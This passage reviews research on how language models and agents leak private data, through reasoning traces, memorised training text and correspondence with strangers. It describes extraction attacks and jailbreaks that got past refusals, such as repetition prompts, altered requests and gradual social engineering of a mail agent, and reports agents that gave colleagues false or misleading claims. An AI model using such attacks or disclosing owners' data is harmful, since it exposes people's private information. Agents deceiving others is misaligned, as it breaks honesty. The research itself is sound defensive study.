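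All eight reasoning models shared more of the facts the task needed than their ordinary counterparts did, but six also revealed more that they should have withheld. On AgentDAM, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for programmers, seven of the eight reasoning models kept data private more often than the ordinary models, though some only slightly. Reasoning seems to harm privacy more when someone asks for a fact directly.

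Green and colleagues read 200 outputs to find out why the leaks happened. Half had a leak in the reasoning trace and half had one in the answer. In the traces, 74.8 percent of leaks were plain recollection, in which the model wrote down the single fact in question. Green and colleagues compare this to being told not to think of a pink elephant. Another 16.5 percent involved several facts.

Leaks in answers had more varied causes. In 39.8 percent of them, the model misjudged what the task or setting called for. In 15.6 percent, it reasoned that the fact was less sensitive than others, and in 10.9 percent it trusted whoever was asking. Only 9.4 percent came from reasoning that ended up in the answer, so reducing private data in the traces would not prevent most leaks in answers.

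Reasoning spilled into the answer in 5.55 percent of outputs on average and in 26.4 percent for s1-32B. These figures are approximate because Green and colleagues detected spills by searching answers for words that typically open a trace, such as "Okay". A spill does not necessarily contain private information.

They also tried to extract the reasoning by adding a request to repeat it, and compared the result with that of a similar request for the system prompt. In 24.7 percent of cases on average, the extracted reasoning contained at least one private fact that the extracted prompt lacked. The system prompt already contained the whole profile, so the trace held nothing new, but it was a second copy that was sometimes easier to extract.

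### What longer reasoning does

Green and colleagues then controlled the length of the trace for three of the reasoning models and three of the profiles. If a model produced its stop marker before the trace reached the set length, the software replaced the marker with a phrase such as "But, wait". Once the trace reached that length, the software ended the reasoning and let the model answer.

Lengthening the reasoning trace from 175 to 1,050 tokens made answers more private by 9.85 percentage points on average, but private data appeared in 12.35 points more of the traces. Two of the models became more cautious with needed facts as well as private data, and shared fewer of the facts that the task needed, by 7.8 and 3.5 points. Switching reasoning off reduced usefulness by 10.75 points on average.

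According to Green and colleagues, the inserted phrases make a model reconsider its decision, which tends to make it share less of everything. Some of the caution may come from the phrases rather than the length of the reasoning, and a model that reasons at length without them might behave differently. Still, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a similar trade-off without inserted phrases. Prompting models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 to reason about privacy norms reduced leaks in their output but made them less helpful.

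*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested a model with reasoning switched on and off, in a setting much closer to a query attack. The system prompt held three invented records, as it might in a hospital portal or tax office. One record belonged to the logged-in user, and a rule forbade the model to tell the user anything about the other two people. The user asked about them in ordinary sentences, without a jailbreak.

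Turning on reasoning lowered the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked records from 55 to 42 percent, but 65 percent of its replies had a leak in either the answer or the trace. For Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, leaks in answers rose from 69 to 79 percent, and 87 percent of replies had a leak in either place. Google's Gemma 4 31B leaked in only 3 percent of its replies, which shows that a model can reason without routinely copying the records. Across the models tested, between 3 and 49 percent of replies leaked in the trace alone. Adding a rule against repeating personal data in the reasoning did not significantly reduce these leaks for any model.

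### Asking for the working in the reply

A user can also ask a model to show its steps in the answer itself. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models, two of them commercial, with 11 kinds of synthetic data and 100 trials of each. The prompt mentioned one item, such as an email address, and a later question asked for it. The question was either plain or told the model to explain its thinking step by step and then give a final answer. The item counted as leaked if it appeared anywhere in the reply.

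| Model | All kinds of data, plain | All kinds of data, step by step | Social Security number, plain | Social Security number, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 99% | 4% | 100% |
| Claude Opus | 46% | 85% | 0% | 51% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 92% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65% | 94% | 12% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 37% | 77% | 0% | 50% |
| o3 | 17% | 64% | 3% | 24% |

The average rose from 52.3 to 86.3 percent. This is good evidence that asking for visible steps can undo a refusal, even on a commercial model. It is weaker evidence of what models write in their own traces, because the steps here were part of an ordinary reply and the question asked for the item outright. The step-by-step version also told the model more firmly to recall the earlier conversation, which may account for some of the increase. The prompt also presented the data as the asker's own, so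 returning it was not much of a breach.

Ahrend and colleagues also varied the number of reasoning tokens. For most models, leakage rose once the researchers allowed any reasoning and then levelled off, perhaps because each trial had only one item to leak. The exception was OpenAI's o3, whose leakage rose from nearly zero at 138 tokens to 53 percent at 1,035. The researchers attribute this to short limits cutting off o3's replies.

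### Redacting the trace

If instructions don't keep private data out of a trace, software can remove it afterwards. Green and colleagues' version pauses the model when its reasoning ends, and a second model, GPT-4o mini, replaces private values with placeholders. The first model then writes its answer from the redacted trace. On average, the privacy score of the answers rose by 3.13 points, but the share of facts needed for the task that the models shared fell by 8.13 points.

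For QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, redaction did not make answers more private. Green and colleagues explain this with another experiment, in which they changed the form of a fact in the trace, for example from "Female" to "Woman", and checked which form the answer used. These two models nearly always used the form in the prompt. They seem to take personal facts from the prompt rather than the trace, so editing the trace has little effect on what they disclose.

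Puerto and colleagues repeated the redaction with a complete list of the private values, so that the detector could not make mistakes. On a test in which a model must reveal a secret only to users with the right password, five of six models still lost 5 to 10.5 points in usefulness, so better detection alone would not eliminate this loss.

A deployed system has no such list and has to find the data itself. Ahrend and colleagues compared several detectors on the replies from their own experiment. Claude Opus, acting as a judge, caught the most leaks, with a recall of 0.85. GLiNER2, a much smaller model that picks out names and numbers, had a recall of 0.56. GLiNER2 scored higher than Opus (0.84 to 0.74) on a measure that weights card and Social Security numbers nine times as heavily as names, although the margins of error overlap. Every detector did poorly on at least one model. On DeepSeek-R1's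 long replies, the Opus judge scored only 0.26, and a set of simple text patterns did best, with 0.64.

Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*: the redacting model has to read all the private data, so an attacker gains another system to target.

### Changing how the model reasons

Other remedies try to stop the model from writing the data in the first place. Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, do this by steering the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. They record the activations *H* at the end of the prompt for many examples and average them separately for examples that led to a leak (μ_leak) and examples that did not (μ_safe). The difference gives a direction associated with leaking:

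*S* = (μ_leak − μ_safe) / ‖μ_leak − μ_safe‖

When the model runs, the software replaces *H* with *H* + λ*S*. A negative λ moves the activations away from leaking, and a larger magnitude moves them further. The method requires no retraining, but it does require access to the model's internals, so a customer of a commercial API can't use it.

Das and colleagues instead fine-tuned five open models on 350 medical and financial examples with sanitised reasoning. Puerto and colleagues used no private data. They trained six small models to follow instructions about the style and format of their reasoning, on the theory that a model that can do this will also follow a privacy rule. Their method uses one set of added weights for the trace and switches to another for the answer.

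| Remedy | Model | Private data in traces | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Batra and colleagues) | QwQ-32B | In 72.7% of traces before, 59.5% after | Score rose from 0.81 to 0.84 |
| Steering (Batra and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | In 38.5% of traces before, 31.6% after | Score fell from 0.76 to 0.71 |
| Sanitised examples (Das and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 6.8% of trace tokens before, 1.5% after | Score fell by 3.3 points out of 100 |
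| Instruction training (Puerto and colleagues) | Qwen 3 14B | Privacy score for traces rose from 12 to 90 out of 100 on the password test | Accuracy on mathematics fell from 45% to 28% |

Steering had a small downside, but most of QwQ-32B's traces still leaked. The fine-tuning results look better, though a language model judged how useful the answers were. Das and colleagues' table also mistakenly lists a reduction for QwQ-32B that is larger than the starting rate. They also tried a long privacy prompt, but it slightly raised the share of private tokens in two models' traces, in line with the other evidence that instructions alone don't work.

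Puerto and colleagues' method produced the largest change and had the clearest drawback. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on mathematics fell from about 38 to 22 percent. Privacy scores that combine traces and answers rose by about 22 points on each of two benchmarks, but nearly all of the gain was in the traces. On the benchmark built from real chatbot conversations, the answers of five of the six models became less private. A provider that hides its traces would therefore be improving text that customers don't see while making the visible answers worse.

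Developers also have a reason to leave traces alone, since they read them to check what a model is doing. Puerto and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning against a monitor of the trace, citing research in which it taught models to conceal misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

### When the provider hides the trace

Several providers withhold the raw trace. Green and colleagues chose open models partly because many commercial ones don't expose it. When Ahrend and colleagues asked o3 for its steps, it replied 35 percent of the time that it could not share its internal reasoning. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) omitted GPT-5.4 from its comparison of traces because none was available. These are researchers' experiences with particular interfaces, not stated policies, and providers can change what they display.

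Hiding the trace removes the easiest way to read it, so the rates of private data in open models' traces can't be taken as rates of exposure for a commercial chatbot. The same applies to Green and colleagues' figures for spills and extraction, which also come only from open models, most of them released by early 2025.

Some interfaces keep a model's hidden reasoning in the context for later turns, and Otroshi Shahreza cites OpenAI's developer guide as an example. He simulated this by removing another person's record from the context, keeping the earlier reasoning that mentioned it, and asking the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did.

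Hiding the trace also does not stop the final answer from leaking private information. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* tested four models on 1,000 tasks that combine information from several tools, and found that 82.4 percent of the traces and 81.4 percent of the final answers leaked a sensitive conclusion.

Finally, an attacker can infer private facts from answers that depend on the hidden reasoning. Otroshi Shahreza asked models for values they had to work out from a record, such as the age difference between the user and another person. He asked each question about two versions of the record with different correct answers, so that a model could not do well by guessing. Qwen3 8B got both versions right in 19 percent of pairs with reasoning off and 75 percent with reasoning on. The answers contained no names or numbers from the record, so a filter searching for those would not catch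 them.

Refusals also revealed private information. When asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B looked up the record in its reasoning before responding. It refused for 75 percent of people with a diagnosis and 25 percent of people without one, and it answered "no" for most of the people without one. After a single refusal, an attacker who began with even odds would be 75 percent sure that the person had a diagnosis.

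## Measurements of personal data memorised in training

In most experiments described so far, researchers put the secret in the model's context. Personal data can also be in the weights, because developers train models on web pages, emails and company files that contain it.

### Why some strings stay in the weights

During training, the software shows the model a document, checks what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. For a document of *n* tokens, it tries to reduce

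loss = −log [*p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)]

A language model can predict most text fairly well from general patterns, such as grammar and common facts, but a phone number follows no such pattern. If the model has not stored a number of ten random digits, it can give each digit a probability of only about 0.1, so the number adds about 23 nats to the loss. The model can remove that loss only by storing the digits. Each time the number appears, training pushes the weights a little further towards storing it, which is why models recall repeated strings more easily. Training for several passes over the same data has a similar effect.

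Language models do not retain most of their training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that in earlier tests, many models could complete roughly 1 percent of their training text word for word when given the preceding 50 or so tokens.

A model that gives someone's correct address may be reciting a memorised passage, such as an email signature. It may instead have learned to associate the name with the address, so that it can give the address in a sentence that never appeared in training. Or it may have guessed. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) mentions that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could supply a correct postcode for a made-up street address in San Francisco, which required only knowledge of the city's postcodes. Similarly, anyone who knows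 that a company's email addresses consist of first name, dot, surname can guess an employee's address without having seen it.

An address that the model guesses correctly may cause the victim as much trouble as one it memorised. But a correct guess doesn't show that the model memorised the victim's data, and the attacker could often have made the same guess without the model.

### What GPT-2 revealed

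Carlini and colleagues showed that large models can memorise particular passages even when, on average, they predict new text almost as well as their training text. Many researchers had taken this similarity to mean that the models memorised very little. The team had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and looked for passages to which it assigned a much higher probability than a separate reference model did. Such passages may come from GPT-2's training data, whereas text with a high probability under both models is likely to be ordinary.

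"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" reports results for 18 versions of a method for extracting memorised text from GPT-2, with 100 passages checked from each. OpenAI helped confirm that more than 600 of the 1,800 passages were exact copies of training text. For the best version, 67 of the 100 passages were copies. One passage contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

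Those details were already public as contact information for a software project. Carlini and colleagues argue that reproducing them elsewhere can still violate contextual integrity, for instance if a chatbot gives someone's phone number to a stranger who asked about something else.

Some of the extracted strings appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 was still trained on each of them many times, because OpenAI went through the training data about 12 times and a string can occur repeatedly within one document. The attack ranked passages using the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to text, so someone who saw only a chatbot's replies could not have ranked them this way.

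### What chat training hid

Nasr and colleagues replaced slow manual checks with an automatic search. They combined four public collections of training text into a 9-terabyte corpus and counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens (about 38 words) from it.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, rarely reproduced memorised text when prompted with random snippets of Wikipedia. Only 0.02 percent of the tokens it generated belonged to copied passages, compared with at least 0.85 percent for a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. Either the chat model had memorised much less, or its chat training stopped it from reproducing what it had memorised.

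The researchers gave the chat model an endless repetitive task. After a few hundred repetitions, it often abandoned the task and wrote unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. They suspect that long repetition acts like the marker that separates documents during training, after which a model ignores the earlier text and starts something new. In this state, the model produced memorised text 150 times as often as before. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

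They then took the 1,000 longest of these passages and gave both models everything except the last 50 tokens. The chat model completed 3.5 percent of them exactly, while its sister model completed 75 percent. The chat model had produced every one of these passages during the attack, so they were clearly still in its weights. Anyone who tested it only by asking it to continue known text would have wrongly concluded that it retained almost none of them.

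Nasr and colleagues also searched 15,000 of the model's outputs for personal data and checked what they found against the corpus. They report that 16.9 percent of the outputs contained memorised personal data. Of the outputs that appeared to contain such data, 85.8 percent contained genuine data. The count includes phone numbers and home addresses, but also ordinary items such as web addresses and social media handles. A normal user would have seen personal data less often, since the model rarely recited memorised text unless someone attacked it.

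The researchers told OpenAI about the problem in August 2023 and published after 90 days. A later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports that a patch has stopped this particular attack but the general problem remains. It raises the number of passages recovered from ChatGPT to 27,171. The same kind of attack on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recovered only 23 passages, at a cost of $113.

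The 2025 paper also describes an attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own version of a model. After the researchers trained ChatGPT to continue text instead of chatting, more than 23 percent of their attempts produced training data. The attack requires fine-tuning access as well as queries, so a company that offers only a chatbot is not exposed to it, but the result is further evidence that chat training leaves memorised text in place.

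### Jailbreaks aimed at personal data

An attacker may want one person's details rather than whatever a model happens to recite. *PIG* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts jailbreak methods to this aim. The attack puts invented examples before the question, each showing an assistant giving out the same kind of data about someone else. A program then changes the examples a few words at a time to make the model more likely to begin its answer with the requested item.

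To test for memorised data, the researchers used the Enron emails, a public archive of messages from a bankrupt American energy company. They asked four open models for people's email addresses, with 200 questions in each setting. The table shows how often the reply contained the correct address when the prompt included five example pairs of names and addresses. "Jailbroken" is an earlier collection of 29 jailbreak techniques.

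| Model | Plain request | Jailbroken | PIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.5% | 49.0% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 51.5% | 47.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 47.0% | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.5% | 38.5% | 41.0% |

PIG raised the average success rate from about 25 percent with plain requests to about 52 percent, but the older collection did better on two of the four models. Without the five examples, PIG never obtained a correct address from any model, although every reply contained something that looked like one.

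That last result makes the source of the correct answers uncertain. The examples may have helped the models recall addresses, but may also have shown them how such addresses are usually formed. Wang and colleagues assume that the models were trained on the Enron emails, and they did not test the same questions on a model trained without those emails. The table therefore shows how often an attacker would get a correct address, not how many addresses the models had memorised.

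PIG also needs more than queries to attack these models, because the program that adjusts the examples uses the model's weights. For commercial models, the researchers reused prompts that had worked on open ones. They report average success rates of 87.1 percent on GPT-4o and 58.6 percent on Claude 3.5. The secrets in those tests were made-up account numbers, passwords and similar items in the system prompt, so the rates do not measure extraction of memorised data. A stricter system prompt reduced the rate from 97.1 to 77.1 percent on GPT-4o and from 85.7 to 31.4 percent on Claude 3.5.

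Many replies in the system-prompt tests both refused the request and leaked the secret. When Llama 2 had the stricter prompt, an automatic classifier counted 94.3 percent of its replies to PIG as refusals, yet 91.4 percent of replies contained the secret. In one published example, the model outputs a private key in full and then apologises that it cannot share it.

### Adding up several prompts and versions

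An attacker can also query more than one model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) points out that developers release models in several sizes and update them regularly, often with much of the same training data. Larger models and longer prompts extract more on average, but some passages can be extracted only with a shorter prompt, a smaller model or an earlier version. An attacker who combines the results of all these attacks therefore gets more than the best single attack could extract.

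The tests mainly used Pythia, a family of open models released with their training data and many intermediate versions. Combining prompts, model sizes and versions increased the total extracted by up to two times. Removing duplicates from the training data reduced extraction, but the combined attack on a model trained without duplicates recovered about as much as the best single attack on the standard model.

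More and colleagues picked 2,000 items of personal data from the training set and gave the models the text that came just before each one. An attack succeeded if the item appeared in the next 100 tokens. The best single model produced 22.16 percent of the items. Counting an item as found if any model size produced it raised the figure to 30.97 percent, and combining versions from different points in training raised it to 33.07 percent.

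Some of this increase could come from extra chances to guess. If a model has a 5 percent chance of guessing an item, five independent attempts have a 23 percent chance of including the right answer. More and colleagues counted a success whenever any of the answers was right, which they could check because they had the training data. An attacker who gets a different phone number from each of five models still has to find out which one, if any, is real, and the researchers acknowledge that this checking takes additional resources.

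The attacker in this experiment also had the exact words that came before each item in training, and the Pythia models had no chat training to make them refuse. Someone who knows only a name and uses a commercial chatbot would probably extract less. They normally couldn't get the intermediate versions of the model either, although they could save answers from each public release before its developer withdrew it.

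### Whole books from commercial models

The clearest recent evidence on commercial models concerns copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until the model complied.

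They measured success by the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in order, counting only nearly exact passages with at least 100 matching words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
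| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly report the best run, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1's figure of 4 percent, which is still about 3,200 words of this book, is low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter.

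Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. The attack on *A Game of Thrones* recovered nothing from GPT-4.1 that met the standard. The model wrote scenes with the book's characters and much of its plot, but in different words.

These results show that queries could still extract long memorised passages from commercial models in 2025, despite refusals and filters. They are much weaker evidence about personal data. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised heavily, and famous novels exist online in many copies, while a private person's address may appear on a single page. The attacker also needs some text to start from, and the first sentence of a novel is much easier to find than the words that precede someone's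 address in an unknown document.

Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product by 29 November 2025, but the procedure still worked on some of the tested systems on 9 December. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement of memorised personal data for the commercial models of 2026. The best public figure for a commercial chatbot is still the 16.9 percent measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old.

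### How to prove that a model memorised something

If researchers have the training data, they can search it for the model's output. Otherwise they need output so long or unusual that chance can't explain a match with known text. Nasr and colleagues set their threshold by comparing news articles with a large collection of older training text. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap of more than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to 50 to be safe.

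Personal data is usually much shorter than 50 tokens, so whether a match shows memorisation depends on how hard the item is to predict. One of the strings from GPT-2 was a random 128-bit identifier, which a model would have less than one chance in 10³⁸ of guessing. An email address made from a person's name and employer could easily be a guess, even if it matches exactly.

For predictable items, researchers can put the same questions to a model that was not trained on the data. Suppose one model gives the correct address for 41 percent of people, and an otherwise similar model trained without the Enron emails does so for 30 percent. Only the difference of 11 percentage points is then evidence of memorisation. This control is straightforward for researchers who train their own models, but nobody outside a commercial developer can retrain its model without the emails.

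Ahmed and colleagues used a different control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue its opening, which suggests that the method doesn't produce false successes. But all four also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in a collection widely used for training. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that a text was missing from the training data.

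Closed training sets also make counts of memorised text too low. When Nasr and colleagues checked 494 of ChatGPT's outputs by hand with a search engine, they found 150 that were copied from the web, but they had found only 70 by searching their own 9-terabyte corpus. A larger corpus would reveal more, but both methods can confirm only text that is already public. If a model output a patient record from a hospital's private files, researchers outside the hospital could not tell it from a plausible invention. Published measurements are therefore least reliable for private data, whose disclosure would do the most harm.

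### When a model counts as anonymous

These measurements matter to developers because of European data protection law. The law does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model is anonymous has far fewer duties after training. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

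The Board told regulators to decide case by case whether such models are anonymous, and rejected the idea that they always are because they contain only numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used in training, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

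The Board gave no number for "insignificant", and an average extraction rate isn't enough to show that a model meets the standard. If a model has memorised only one person's phone number, a test on thousands of randomly chosen people will probably miss it, but the model still fails the standard for that person. Attacks that cost a few hundred dollars and require no special access are also hard to dismiss as unreasonable means.

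Developers are expected to document their case, including how they selected the training data, whether they used protections such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood known attacks. The experiments on ChatGPT suggest that this testing should include searching the training data for matches to the model's output and testing the model as it was before chat training, neither of which outsiders can do.

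## Simulations and case reports of agents and products that talk to outsiders

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers could question a model whose context already held the secret, and they did not address how a stranger would get that access. If a personal assistant handles its owner's correspondence, a stranger already has it, because anyone who knows the assistant's email address or chat account can write to it.

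Such an assistant also lacks the protection that user permissions can give a company's document search. It logs in as the mailbox's owner, so it searches with the owner's rights no matter who sent the message that prompted the search. Unless the operator adds another check, the mail stays private from the outsider only if the model declines to search it or share its contents.

The model has little to base that judgement on, because the owner's instructions and a stranger's message both arrive as text, and a display name doesn't prove who is writing. The assistant can't refuse to talk to strangers either, since its owner wants it to arrange meetings and answer colleagues.

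### An outsider asks for the mail

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to try to break assistants of this kind over two weeks. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging accounts, memory files and a computer's command line. Four agents used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and an email account, and people other than the owner could also message it on Discord, a group chat service.

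For the disclosure test, the researchers set up an agent called Jarvis, running Kimi K2.5, for an invented owner named Daniel Varga. They filled his mailbox with ordinary correspondence. In one thread, he asks a shop for a refund and gives his bank account number, Social Security number and home address. In another, he tells a friend that he is pre-diabetic and in a relationship he has hidden from his parents. The emails did not mark any of these details as secret.

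An outsider then wrote to Jarvis on Discord. He mentioned Daniel by name and said that his own team would email the agent about a project. He cited a deadline and asked for a list of all emails from a 12-hour period, with senders and subjects, and Jarvis listed six emails.

Next he asked for the text and a summary of each email. Jarvis returned the refund correspondence unredacted, including the Social Security number and the bank account number. The email itself was only the shop's short acknowledgement, but the agent added details from Daniel's earlier messages as context. When the outsider asked Jarvis to check for anything missing, it produced a full list of 18 emails, including the letter to the friend.

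Jarvis had refused when asked directly for the Social Security number. While the researchers were preparing the mailbox, it had also declined to email certain details, including that number, so the researchers had to send those details by hand. The model evidently treated the number as sensitive when a request drew attention to it, but not when it was one line in an email it was asked to summarise.

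The same researcher got more from another agent, Ash, by asking for a little more each time. He began by complaining that Ash kept telling him his emails had arrived empty and blaming him for it. After Ash apologised, he asked for the subjects of his own messages and received four. He then said that his colleagues had sent related ones, that he was running late, and that a table of everything since the previous day would be quicker. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the contents of nine unrelated emails. A third agent, Doug, refused to arrange a meeting between a stranger and its owner but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

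The Jarvis case involves one agent, one requester and one conversation. Shapira and colleagues state that they wanted to establish that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. One example is enough to show that they exist, but it provides almost no information about frequency. Even if the conversation had been a randomly chosen trial, one success in one attempt would be compatible with any true rate from about 2.5 to 100 percent. The conversation was not randomly chosen, though, because twenty people tried whatever they thought might work and the paper presents the most instructive results. The paper also describes failed attempts, including a request for the agents' configuration files.

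The researchers had also not restricted the agents' tools, and the software was at an early stage. A product that limited what each correspondent could ask for might have stopped both mailbox leaks. The case still shows a route that testing only direct requests would have missed.

### A secret that colleagues keep asking about

Simulations can supply the rates that case reports lack. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which nobody is trying to steal anything. Four employees have left their personal agents to settle who takes which task. Bob, an engineer, is assigned to one task, and one of two data scientists, Alice or Carol, must join him. Their private messages show that neither will work with him, because of repeated harassment and sexist comments. Each has confided in a colleague outside the team and asked her not to pass it on.

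Another employee's agent chairs the discussion and asks any agent that turns down a task for "the actual obstacle". An agent trying to keep its employee away from Bob can give the true reason, offer a misleading one, decline to explain, or accept the task. If neither woman's agent accepts, Bob's task stays unfilled.

Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times under each of three confidentiality instructions. Each run had two agents to observe, for a total of 140 agents per instruction. The last three columns of the table cover only agents that tried to avoid Bob, so they do not add up to 100 percent.

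| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misled with true facts only | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Do not reveal or hint at private matters | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Stronger and more specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The instructions worked well against open disclosure, but many agents said something misleading instead. A typical false claim was that Alice was well prepared for the other task, although she had told a friend that she wasn't. Under the middle instruction, 41 agents made false claims, and 20 of them had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. Most of the increase in deception came with the first instruction, and the stronger one did not add to it. In a separate test on five of the models, adding a rule against lying made almost no difference.

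Alice's lack of preparation was also private, and she had mentioned it in the same conversation as her wish to avoid Bob, but the instructions protected it much less. Agents revealed it in 25 percent of cases with no instruction, 12 percent with the middle one and 16 percent with the strongest. They treated it as ordinary information about work. An operator therefore can't assume that the model will apply a general confidentiality rule to everything the owner would want kept private.

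Taraz and colleagues read the reasoning of 38 agents that had revealed the wish to avoid Bob under the middle instruction. These agents usually began by reasoning correctly that the matter was private, but some step in the procedure always led them to reveal it. In some runs, the chair proposed to settle the question by a coin toss or a ruling. In others, the deadline was approaching with the assignments still invalid, or a colleague asked a direct yes-or-no question. The chair also listed possible answers when asking what the obstacle was. One of these was "a colleague", and agents often took this as permission to say that a colleague was the problem.

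Only five agents mentioned the harassment or the threat to quit over it, most of them in private messages to the manager. The others typically wrote that the pairing on the task was a problem, usually in a channel that Bob could read. Before posting, they tended to check that the message didn't name a person or an incident. They did not check what a reader could infer, and Bob could easily infer who was meant because the task had only one possible partner.

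For the same reason, the 1 percent figure is a lower limit on what colleagues might learn. It counts only agents that gave Bob or the pairing as the reason, and leaves out cases in which Bob could guess the reason because an agent refused to work on his task and would not explain why. In the digit experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, stricter confidentiality rules could make a suppressed number easier to recover, so a drop in open disclosure does not prove that leakage fell.

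Of two commercial models given the middle instruction, Claude Opus 5 rarely revealed the preference but often misled the others, while GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it more often and deceived less. Protecting the secret also interfered with the work, since only 16 of the 70 open-model runs under that instruction ended with every task properly filled.

All these rates come from one scenario, and Taraz and colleagues do not claim that the rates would hold in another. The two agents in each run react to each other, so 140 agents provide less evidence than 140 independent trials would. This dependence is unlikely to explain a fall from 71 to 1 percent.

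### Services that ask for too much

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) studied assistants that deal with an agent that has a motive to pry, unlike the chair in the previous simulation, which only needs the tasks filled. A user's assistant negotiates with the agent of a travel, property or insurance business. That agent holds the list of options the assistant needs, but it also asks for private details under plausible business pretexts. The assistant contacts the business first because its owner wants a holiday or a policy, so the attacker doesn't have to.

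The benchmark has 12 invented users, with emails, calendars, and medical and financial records, and 611 privacy attacks. Each attack targets one item, which belongs to one of three groups:

- items unrelated to the task, such as a relative's employer;
- items related to the task that the business has no need to know;
- items that help with the task but that the assistant should share only in general terms.

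For example, a property agent may need to know that a couple wants room for guests, but not that one partner's parents visit every month from Vancouver. GPT-5, as judge, compared the assistant's messages with the private text each attack targeted.

The table gives the results for travel planning. "Plan completed" is the average share of the plan's required parts that the assistant delivered.

| Model | Attacks that obtained the item | Plan completed |
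|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 83.1% |

The paper's headline range is 37 to 88 percent. The lower figure appears to be an average over all three kinds of business, while the higher is for travel alone.

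Claude Sonnet 4 leaked more of the information that was relevant to its task. In the insurance and property tasks, attacks obtained 91 to 94 percent of the items that were useful in summary form, 78 to 83 percent of those that were related but private, and 58 to 72 percent of those that were unrelated. The assistant tended to disclose the useful items in raw detail when a summary would have been enough. Attacks also worked better when the pretext was plausible. Those seeking health information succeeded 96 percent of the time in insurance, where such questions are normal, and 50 percent of the time in property.

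Gomaa and colleagues conclude that models that plan better also leak more. The table supports this, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between its two columns, but it covers only seven models. Part of the pattern may also arise because an assistant that leaves a third of the plan unfinished has less to discuss with the business, and so fewer chances to reveal anything.

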